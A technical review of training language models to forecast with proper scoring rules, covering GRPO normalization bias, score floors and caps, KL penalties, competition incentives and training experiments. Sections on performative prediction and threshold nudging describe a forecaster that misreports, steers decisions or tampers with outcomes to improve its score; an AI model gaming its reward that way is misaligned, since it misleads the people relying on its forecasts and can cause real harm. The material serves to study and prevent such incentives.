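Take a yes/no question whose true probability is q, and suppose the rollouts cluster closely around a forecast p. Under the negative Brier score, a rollout that answers p + d, with d small, earns about 2(1 − p)d more than a rollout at p if the outcome is yes, and about 2pd less if it is no. On average, its advantage is

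q × 2(1 − p)d − (1 − q) × 2pd = 2(q − p)d.

Training therefore raises forecasts that are below q, lowers those above it, and stops at q.

Now let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts in the group. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − p)s after a yes and 2ps after a no. Dividing by these cancels the factors 2(1 − p) and 2p, which leaves an average advantage of

q × d/s − (1 − q) × d/s = (2q − 1)d/s.

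The push no longer depends on the current forecast p. If q is below one half, forecasts move down until they reach 0, and if q is above one half, they move up to 1. The log score and other smooth proper scores have the same result, because the division removes the score's slope. In effect, the trainer has replaced the Brier score with the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards reporting the median.

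This derivation only works for rollouts that are close together. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the division does little harm while a model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bias appears as the answers converge, and then reinforces itself. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with large groups, training aims at the forecast that would be right if each outcome's probability were divided by the standard deviation of the rewards after that outcome. For clustered rollouts and the Brier score, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. An event with a probability of 0.20 has odds of 1 to 4. When the forecasts are at the honest 0.20, training aims at odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06. Once the forecasts reach that level, it aims at odds of 1 to 64, a probability of about 0.015.

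Bereket and Leskovec observed this in two experiments. They first trained a simple model that could only pick one of 99 probabilities, on questions from 20 categories with known rates. With the division, it learned to give the lowest available probability to every category with a rate below one half and the highest to every category with a rate above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. They then used the log score to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The share of correct yes/no calls barely differed (67% and 68%), because moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 leaves it on the same side of one half.

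The same pattern appears on real-world forecasting questions. In a 2025 study of Polymarket questions by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after training with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. Ye and colleagues made the same comparison on questions that could have more than two outcomes, where in theory the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. In their runs, it made forecasts too sharp.

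For single numbers, dividing by the standard deviation also shifts forecasts from the mean to the median. Under squared error, a rollout slightly above the others gains when the outcome is higher and loses when it is lower, in proportion to how far away the outcome is. The division removes the distance and leaves only the direction, so the forecasts settle where higher and lower outcomes are equally likely. Quantile forecasts are distorted more, because the division cancels the unequal weights in the pinball loss. The table shows the effect in the inflation example, where the model gives 2% inflation a probability of 0.45, 3% a probability of 0.35 and 6% a probability of 0.20.

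| Reward | Best report | Where training with the division leads |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, "above 4%?" | 0.20 | 0 |
| Squared error | 3.15% | 3% |
| Absolute error | 3% | 3% |
| Pinball loss for the 90% quantile | 6% | 3% |

Only absolute error is unaffected, because its slope is the same size on both sides of the outcome. The interval score is strongly affected. If the two ends of the range vary equally and independently across rollouts, training with a reward meant to produce 90% ranges would settle on ranges that contain the outcome about 40% of the time.

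The problem is less severe for full distributions. Suppose the truth is a bell curve, and the rollouts all report bell curves with the right centre but slightly different widths. Narrower curves score better when the outcome is near the centre, and wider curves score better when it is far away. Far outcomes are less common but give wider curves a larger advantage, and the division removes that extra advantage. Under the CRPS, the width would settle at 81% of the true width, so nominal 90% ranges would contain the outcome 82% of the time. Under the log score, the figures are 67% and 73%. The model would be overconfident, but it would not collapse to certainty as it does on yes/no questions.

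The obvious fix is to leave out the division. Bereket and Leskovec got equally good calibration from two other methods: RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, and PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. But in the 2025 Polymarket study, the model trained without the division or other safeguards sometimes mixed Chinese and English or wrote gibberish, so the team added penalties for both.

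The drawback is probably greater for numbers. Brier scores are always between 0 and 1, but squared errors on a question about government debt in dollars would be far larger than those on a question about inflation. A trainer can make the errors comparable by dividing them by a number fixed in advance, such as a measure of how much the series has varied in the past. This multiplies every reward on a question by the same constant whatever the outcome, so the best report doesn't change.

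### Floors, caps and penalties for leaving the original model

Trainers who use the log score usually set a lower limit for it, and the effect depends on how they set it. The scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues limits the whole forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, so a report of 0 counts as 0.001 for "yes" and 0.999 for "no". The model has no reason to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million event, but the honest report is still best for every probability within the limits.

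Ye and colleagues show that a slightly different floor stops the score from rewarding honest forecasts. It leaves the forecast unchanged and raises only the probability given to the actual outcome, if that was below 0.001. A model that reports 0 then gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen, and the same penalty as a report of 0.001 when it does. Their proof covers events with a probability below the floor, but the incentive also applies to some events above it. With a floor of 0.001, reporting 0 scores better on average than an honest forecast for any event the model considers less likely than about 0.27%. With a floor of 0.01, the limit is about 2.7%. The gain per question is tiny, but it rewards the model for calling unlikely events impossible. The Brier score avoids the problem because it needs no floor.

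Squared error, absolute error and the CRPS have no upper limit, so a trainer might cap them to keep a few huge misses from dominating an update, but this is risky. If the trainer in the inflation example caps absolute error at two points, the best forecast falls from 3% to 2%, because the error in the 6% case counts as two points either way. Capping the CRPS at 1 has a similar effect on distributions. The honest report then has an expected score of 0.50, while a report that drops the 6% case and gives 0.56 to 2% and 0.44 to 3% scores 0.40 (lower is better). Without the cap, the honest report scores 0.73 and the other scores 0.86. A safer way to limit the CRPS is to add up the Brier scores only over a fixed range of thresholds, say from −5% to 15%. The score then can't exceed 20, and no report has a better expected score than the honest one.

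Many training methods also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the reference model's. It prevents the text from degenerating, but Turtel and colleagues dropped it because it makes the model trade forecast quality against staying close to the reference model.

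A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the original model's answers to a yes/no question form a bell curve with standard deviation s. Under the Brier score, the trained model's average answer ends up between the true probability and the original average, and keeps a share of the original error equal to

(β/2) / (β/2 + s²).

If the original answers average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the true probability is 0.20, a β of 0.005 leads to an average answer of 0.24, and a β of 0.001 leads to 0.21. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 in their gene experiment and still got well-calibrated forecasts, so a small penalty seems tolerable for yes/no questions.

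For numbers, the same formula applies to squared error, but the result depends on the units, even when the forecasting problem is the same. If the model states inflation in percentage points and its original answers have a standard deviation of one point, a β of 0.005 preserves only 0.25% of the original error, so the penalty has almost no effect. If it writes 3% as 0.03, the squared errors shrink by a factor of 10,000 and the same β preserves 96%, so the penalty overwhelms the reward for accuracy.

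The penalty also affects the forecast when a developer treats the spread of a model's rollouts as its predictive distribution, as Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*. If each rollout is rewarded on its own squared error, the expected reward is highest when every rollout gives the mean. Any spread left after training then comes from the penalty, and its size depends on β and the original model rather than on how uncertain the quantity is. Park and colleagues keep a penalty with a fixed reference model, but they reward each rollout for its contribution to the group's CRPS, so the reward itself also encourages spread.

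Periodically replacing the reference model with the current model, as was done in the 2025 Polymarket study, helps with yes/no outcomes, single numbers and full distributions. The penalty for moving away from the reference then slows training without pulling the forecasts back to where they started.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Most forecasting competitions add up each contestant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the best total. Contestants then want the best chance of finishing first rather than the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both are honest, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead,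 she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this two-player game in 2007 and found that forecasters who care about their rank typically exaggerate. Real contestants do too. Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 Kaggle competition on college basketball, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

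The opportunity exists for all three targets, with one partial exception. Suppose two forecasters both hold the beliefs in the inflation example, those beliefs are correct, and one of the forecasters reports them honestly.

| Target | Honest report | Rival's report | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above 4%?" (Brier score) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Mean (squared error) | 3.15% | 3.1% | 80% |
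| Median (absolute error) | 3% | any other number | at most 45% |
| Distribution (CRPS) | 2%: 0.45; 3%: 0.35; 6%: 0.20 | 2%: 0.56; 3%: 0.44 | 80% |

In the last row, the rival wins four months out of five by leaving out the possibility of high inflation, although its expected CRPS is worse. A contest on full distributions therefore rewards contestants for leaving out the tail, which a single number or a yes/no answer would not show.

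With two contestants, reporting the median is safe because no other number is closer to the outcome more than half the time. With three, a forecaster can gain by moving away from the median. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, three forecasters predict a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one moves to just below 0.5 while the others stay, it wins almost half the time.

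*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with many questions, a forecaster who is far ahead of the rest can do better by hedging, which means reporting probabilities closer to 0.5, than by reporting honestly. Organizers often assume that having enough questions removes the incentive to exaggerate, but here the incentive is to understate confidence. In the paper's setting, one contestant knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing and always report 0.5. If there are 32 events and the informed contestant is 90% sure of each, reporting 0.9 loses the contest after 10 or more surprises, while reporting 0.7 loses only after 13 or more. Hedging lowers the contestant's expected score but makes losing the contest less likely.

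The incentive to hedge is small. In this case the honest contestant loses about one contest in 1,200 and the hedger about one in 180,000, so hardly anyone would notice the difference. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither can predict the other's reports well. Exaggeration by contestants who are behind seems a bigger worry in practice.

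No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly best, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. Their solution is a lottery. With n contestants and a score between 0 and 1, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A contestant can't change the others' scores, so the best report is the one with the best expected score. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the forecaster at 0.8 now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. The method also works for means and medians, provided the score is bounded, which rules out the unbounded log score.

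The drawback is that with n contestants, even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, or 2% in a field of 100. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and awards the prize to the contestant who wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but this version guarantees honesty only if the events are unrelated.

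The formula subtracts the other contestants' scores for the same reason that RLOO subtracts the other rollouts' rewards. Dividing by the total of all scores would also produce valid chances of winning, but Witkowski and colleagues show that it distorts the incentives towards unlikely outcomes. Scores tend to be high when the likely outcome happens, so dividing by their total makes success on that outcome count for less. GRPO is biased towards the likely outcome instead, because its divisor is largest after a surprise.

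### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can alter what it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The higher the forecast, the more customers withdraw their money. An honest forecast is then one that is still correct after people have read it. The example has three such forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

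The Brier score doesn't favour the harmless forecast of 10% over the forecast of 90%. An honest forecast of probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can get a lower one by being dishonest. If it announces that a run is certain, the run becomes 94.6% likely and the expected score is 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster that only minimised its score would therefore cause the run and overstate the run's probability.

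In general, the best-scoring report p for a yes/no question under the Brier score, if it isn't 0 or 1, satisfies

p − (probability after the report) = k × (p − 0.5),

where k is how many points the probability moves for each point the forecast moves. If k is 0.1 and the best report is 0.90, the event's actual probability is 0.86. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best report is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

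Yes/no targets are particularly weak here because pushing the probability towards 0 or 1 makes the event more predictable, which improves the expected score. A forecast of a number can raise or lower the outcome without making it more predictable. Suppose each extra point in a published inflation forecast adds 0.3 points to inflation and leaves the uncertainty around it the same. An honest forecast then has the same expected squared error whatever the level of inflation, so the forecaster cannot improve its score by steering inflation, and misreporting makes the score worse. The same holds for absolute error and the CRPS. If the forecast can also affect how uncertain inflation is, the forecaster again has an incentive to influence the outcome, since all these scores are better when the outcome is easier to predict. A model that chooses its own answer and states its confidence in it has a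 related incentive to choose an answer that is easy to be sure about.

In theory, a different formula can solve the problem for yes/no questions. If the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some proper score keeps the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can do this for every possible kind of influence. Even the yes/no solution is hardly practical, because the stakes have to rise exponentially across the probability scale. If k can be as high as 0.5 and the designer wants errors below 0.7 percentage points, their formula penalizes a given error about 360 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proposes a simpler class of scores for yes/no questions, in a model that includes audits.

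Changing the training procedure looks more promising than changing the score. The trainer can hold the outcome's probability fixed while the model adjusts its forecast, then update the probability to reflect the new forecast, and repeat. The model is never rewarded for influencing the outcome, and under suitable conditions it ends up at an honest forecast, though which one depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The method therefore makes the forecast accurate but doesn't prevent it from causing harm.

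Training on events that have already resolved gives a model no credit for influence either, since its forecasts can't change them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a trained model could still steer outcomes. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select models that happen to steer outcomes. Or a model that learned to score well on past events might also optimize its score in a setting where it can predict that its forecasts will affect outcomes.

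One response is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each decision, so that the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing which decision is made. But this gives the forecaster a reason to influence the choice. Suppose a decision-maker wants a project to succeed, and it has a 50% chance under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker picks plan A and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If it says that plan A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks plan B, which is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56.

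Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. A more predictable outcome then helps all of them equally, so none of them gains from bringing it about. Hudson proves that only scores of this form work if the score has to treat all outcomes alike. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, models trained on their own scores became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about the rest. Models trained on the difference in scores became more accurate about all the actions, and the decisions improved. But the proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson has tested the idea only in this simulation.

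### Nudging a number across a threshold

A forecaster might also change the outcome directly, for example by placing orders that move a closing price. The three targets differ sharply in this case. Suppose the forecaster in the inflation example can lower the published figure from 4.05% to 3.95%.

| Target | Score at 4.05% | Score at 3.95% | Gain | Gain relative to the honest expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
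| "Above 4%?" (Brier score) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 375% |
| Single number (absolute error) | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Full distribution (CRPS) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 8% |

The gains can't be compared directly because the Brier score has no units, while absolute error and the CRPS are in percentage points. If a trainer multiplied the reward per point of CRPS by ten, the gain from the same nudge would also be ten times as large. The last column divides each gain by the score that an honest forecaster expects, which removes the units.

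Absolute error cannot change by more than the outcome does, and the same limit applies to the CRPS. In the version for random draws, which Park and colleagues use for training, the outcome appears only in the average distance to the draws. Moving the outcome by 0.1 changes each of those distances by at most 0.1. Squared error has no such limit. Moving inflation by 0.1 points improves the score by about 0.17 when inflation is near 4% but by about 1.4 when it is near 10%. A small move in the outcome can also have a large effect on the log score of a narrow bell curve.

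The yes/no gain is large but rare, since it exists only in months when inflation is heading for just above 4%. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere, the average gain would equal the CRPS gain, because the nudge crosses a 0.1-point range of thresholds and crossing one is worth 0.60, which gives 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06. So a yes/no target creates the same temptation overall but concentrates it in close cases. This concentration matters if each attempt at tampering takes effort or carries a risk, because a forecaster can wait for a month in which the gain is worth it. An interval contract has such a jump at both ends of its range. Real cases of tampering have come from live markets.

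The advantage of single numbers and full distributions over yes/no questions shrinks as the forecaster's power over the outcome grows. Someone who could bring inflation down from 6% to 3% would gain 286% of the expected score under absolute error and 247% under the CRPS, not far from the 375% on the yes/no question. To guard against small nudges, a trainer who wants to keep yes/no scoring can ask for the full distribution and draw the threshold at random after the outcome is known. Honest reporting is still the best strategy under this method, and the forecaster has no single threshold to aim for.

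## Training experiments with yes/no questions

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on thousands of resolved yes/no questions, using the Brier score or the log score as the reward. The trained models were usually more accurate and better calibrated than the originals. It is less clear what they learned, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right, and a model can greatly improve its score just by learning that most answers are no.

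### A 14B model trained on Polymarket questions

In their 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, using the negative Brier score as the reward. They compared standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so pushes forecasts towards 0 and 1, with a version without this division. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group's average. Each model went through the questions in date order and only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes.

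Without safeguards, standard GRPO led to extreme forecasts, and the version without the division led to garbled text. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model trained with standard GRPO reasoned that the chance was "almost zero" and answered 0.000. The team deducted reward for garbled text and missing explanations, limited the length of answers and added a rule for stopping training early. These deductions don't depend on the probability or the outcome, so the honest forecast still has the best expected reward. With the safeguards and another 100,000 computer-generated training questions, 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some garbled phrases remained.

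The test set had 1,265 later Polymarket questions. An unreadable answer counted as a forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

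The combined ReMax forecast beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, while the GRPO model's lead over o1 was not significant. Combining forecasts helped ReMax somewhat because it removes random variation without any training. The market beat every model by a wide margin.

The team also simulated buying one share on every test question. A share pays $1 if the bettor's side is right. The bettor bought "yes" when the model's probability was above the market price and "no" when it was below, and paid one cent on top of the price for costs. The bets based on ReMax cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12%. Those based on o1 made $39.

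A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still make money, because a bet is profitable on average if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability. If the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.60, a forecast of 0.95 has an expected Brier score of 0.36, compared with the market's 0.25, but it leads to the same profitable bet as a forecast of 0.60. ReMax made nearly all its profit on questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance.

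The profit is probably not due to luck. If the prices had been exactly right, the bets would have lost about $13 on average, with a standard deviation of about $14, assuming the questions were unrelated. The lead over o1 is much less certain. If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, their profits would typically differ by about $14 by chance alone.

### How little one outcome reveals

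In the inflation example, the correct answer to "above 4%?" is 0.20. A model that answers 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.1625 instead of 0.16, an increase of 0.0025. In general, an error of e raises the expected score by e². The correct forecast scores 0.64 if inflation is above 4% and 0.04 if it isn't. The standard deviation of that score is 0.24, nearly 100 times the increase caused by the error.

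Group-relative training removes much of this noise by comparing forecasts of the same event. If one rollout says 0.20 and another says 0.25, the better forecast wins by 0.0225 after a no and loses by 0.0775 after a yes. It is ahead by 0.0025 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.04, still 16 times as large. For the average lead to reach twice its standard error, the trainer needs

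16 × q(1 − q)/e² = 16 × 0.16/0.05² ≈ 1,000

questions on which the model makes the same error, where q is the true probability. An error of 0.10 takes about 250 questions and an error of 0.01 about 26,000. More rollouts per question don't help with this kind of noise, since they all share one outcome. Switching to the log score doesn't help either, because the ratio of noise to signal for these two forecasts is again about 16.

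*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested the effect of this noise with school maths problems. Levy trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways on problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first rewarded answers for being close to the correct number. The second replaced the correct number with the result of a weighted coin flip, so a problem with the answer 60 was scored against 100 in 60% of cases and against 0 otherwise. The third rewarded only the format of the answer. After 512 problems, the model trained on correct numbers got about 75% of answers right and the format-only model got 67.5%. The coin-flip model averaged 65% over several runs and usually did worse than the format-only model.

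That result overstates the damage from noise. Levy used standard GRPO, and said in a note added in October 2026 that keeping its division weakens the results of training on outcomes. In this experiment, the division would push an answer of 60 towards 100, which counts as wrong.

Levy also trained models on real outcomes, using questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. The division has the opposite effect, so it can't explain this. Levy blames noise. It is hard to train a model out of this because, if the answer is 50% in every rollout, all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

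Using market prices as the target worked much better. Levy took the 512 most traded Polymarket questions and scored each forecast as if the market price were the true probability. The 1.5B model's average log score rose from −1.66 to −0.42, above the −0.62 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Scoring against a price removes the luck of the outcome, so a five-point error shows up on a single question.

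The drawback of training on market prices is that the model gets the highest reward for repeating the market's price, including its mistakes. Xu and colleagues describe using prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in return for less variance. Levy's test also scored forecasts against prices, so it shows that the model learned to approximate the market, which isn't quite the same as predicting events. The larger studies show that training on noisy outcomes can also work, given thousands of questions and a suitable algorithm.

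### What a model can learn from base rates

A model can correct some errors quickly because they are large and affect many questions. In the scoring-rule comparison by Turtel and colleagues, 27.0% of the training questions resolved yes. By the formula above, about 60 questions are enough to tell a forecaster who always says 0.50 from one who always says 0.27.

A constant forecast is therefore a better benchmark than a coin flip. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with the base rate in each category of question. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026), which trains a model to predict whether risks will materialize, reports the Brier skill score, the percentage improvement over always forecasting the training set's base rate.

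Two other sources give enough detail for this comparison. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe for the company's Tinker training service. It trains two models on 1,024 prediction-market questions with a Brier reward and tests them on 256 later ones. The forecasting company Mantic describes a larger experiment in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post. It uses a log score rescaled so that always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100:

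100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened).

Always answering 18.8%, the share of yes outcomes in the previous quarter's tournament, scores 22.3. That score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved yes.

| Training run | Score | Constant forecast | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | Brier (lower is better) | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
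| Thinking Machines, Qwen3.8-27B | Brier (lower is better) | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| Thinking Machines, GLM-5.3 | Brier (lower is better) | 0.229 | 0.205 | 0.153 |
| Mantic, GPT-OSS-120B | Rescaled log score (higher is better) | 22.3 | 38.6 | 45.8 |

Every untrained model beat the constant forecast, and training widened the lead by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. The trained models had clearly learned more than to give the same forecast for every question. But an untrained model that overestimates the chance of yes will also improve if training just lowers all its forecasts, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgement about individual events.

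In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 generated questions. On 500 similar test questions, its Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and its calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. It beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.226. The results table doesn't include a constant forecast, and that comparison could change the conclusion. The later scoring-rule comparison generated its questions by the same procedure, and 27–28.5% of its questions resolved yes. If the share was 27% in the earlier test too, always answering 0.27 would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the trained model. The evidence from 293 questions written by people on Metaculus is stronger. The Brier score on those fell from 0.247 to 0.179, which a constant forecast could match only if fewer than about 23% or more than about 77% of the questions resolved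 yes.

Models can also learn different base rates for different types of question. The Polymarket test set includes questions such as whether London's highest temperature will be 37–38°F on a given day. Suppose ten such questions cover every possible temperature, so exactly one resolves yes. Answering 50% to all ten gives an average Brier score of 0.25, and answering 10% gives 0.09. A forecaster who knows that the temperature will fall in one of two ranges, each equally likely, scores 0.05. A model can therefore get 80% of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.05 by recognizing the type of question, without knowing anything about the weather. If the model had to predict the temperature itself, the wording of the question would not help in this way, though the model could still learn what is normal for the season.

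*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points to a similar problem with questions generated from news articles, which often describe such a specific combination of events that any sensible forecaster would start from "no". To look for other shortcuts, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to classify questions without any news. They first balanced the yes and no cases so that a constant answer would be right only half the time. They believe that whatever the classifier learned came from easy shortcuts rather than real forecasting.

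Ye and colleagues measured how much training improved their model's forecasts when it had no evidence to read. Most of their questions had several possible outcomes, and they used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all the options. With only the question, the untrained model scored 0.801 and the trained model 0.765. Spreading the probability evenly over the options scores 0.771, so most of the improvement came from no longer doing worse than an even spread. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's lead grew from 0.035 to about 0.06, so more than half of that lead was present without the articles.

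### Five proper scores on the same questions

The scoring-rule comparison is the most direct test of whether the choice of formula matters. Turtel and colleagues generated 8,041 questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and used 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, once with each of five strictly proper scores, keeping the starting model, data and training settings the same. Each run had 200 steps of 32 questions, or 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the training set.

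All five scores favour the honest forecast, but they differ in how hard they push a model towards it. If the true probability is q and the model says p, the average push is

w(p) × (q − p),

where w(p) is the weight that the score gives to a probability of p. Unlike the log score, which favours the extremes, the spherical score gives somewhat more weight to the middle. The other two scores come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where the weight goes. Beta(2,8) concentrates it on low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%.

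The table's second column gives the weight at 10% relative to the weight at 50%. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. The team sampled five forecasts per test question and scored all of them.

| Reward | Weight at 10% (50% = 1) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | AUC | Average tokens per answer |
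|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | – | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five trained models had significantly better Brier scores than the untrained one. The Brier-trained model improved by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.031. The Beta(8,8) model had the worst calibration. This fits the reward's weights, which give a model almost no reason to distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance, and most events in the data set were unlikely. The Beta(8,8) model also wrote the longest answers, so extra computation didn't make up for the poor reward.

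The other four models are too close to rank. The Brier-trained model has the best Brier score and the log-trained model has the best log score, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005. When the team scored one forecast per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) narrowly had the best Brier score. Taking the median of five forecasts improved even the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, a gain about a third as large as the one from training. The team used the same settings for every reward, and some rewards might do better with settings chosen for them.

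The team then estimated where the improvements came from, using a method that team member Ville Satopää and others published in 2021. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest. The table gives each component's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

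| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

These figures come from a statistical model of the forecasts, and their totals differ from the measured improvements by one to two percentage points. Lower bias accounted for 58–78% of the estimated total, depending on the reward. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of the improvement was therefore a general shift towards "no", which a model can learn from the base rate.

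Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for that part. A developer could fit a simple correction to the untrained model's forecasts, for example by lowering them all by the same amount. Xu and colleagues call for comparing proper-score training with a separate calibration step like this, using the same data, model and amount of computing. The scoring-rule comparison doesn't include such a step.

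### Brier or log as the training reward

The main comparison has only one training run per reward, so some differences could be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained models with the log and Brier rewards using three random seeds each. This time the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models, which reversed the order in the main comparison. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread nine times as large as the gap between the two rewards in the main comparison. Both groups had the same average AUC.

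The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier-trained models, although one of the three log-trained models was no better than the Brier-trained ones. The estimated profiles again showed the Brier-trained models using more information and the log-trained models having less bias and less noise. Under the statistical model, each of these differences in profile has a probability above 99.9%, but with three runs per reward, they may not hold for other models or data.

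A noisy forecaster that uses more information is a good choice for someone who can average many forecasts, since averaging reduces noise. Someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the less noisy model.

Ye and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained without dividing by the standard deviation. Their Brier-trained model scored better than their log-trained model on both the Brier score (0.673 against 0.687) and the log score (−1.515 against −1.542). The floor they put on the log score makes it slightly improper, which may have hurt the log-trained model. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect either reward to produce more accurate forecasts in general.

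Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggested that this was because the Brier score is bounded. If one rollout gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens, their rewards differ by 2.3 under the log score but by only 0.018 under the Brier score. For more ordinary forecasts of 20% and 25%, the rewards differ by at most 0.22 under the log score and 0.08 under the Brier score. A single surprising outcome can therefore dominate an update under the log score but has little effect under the Brier score.

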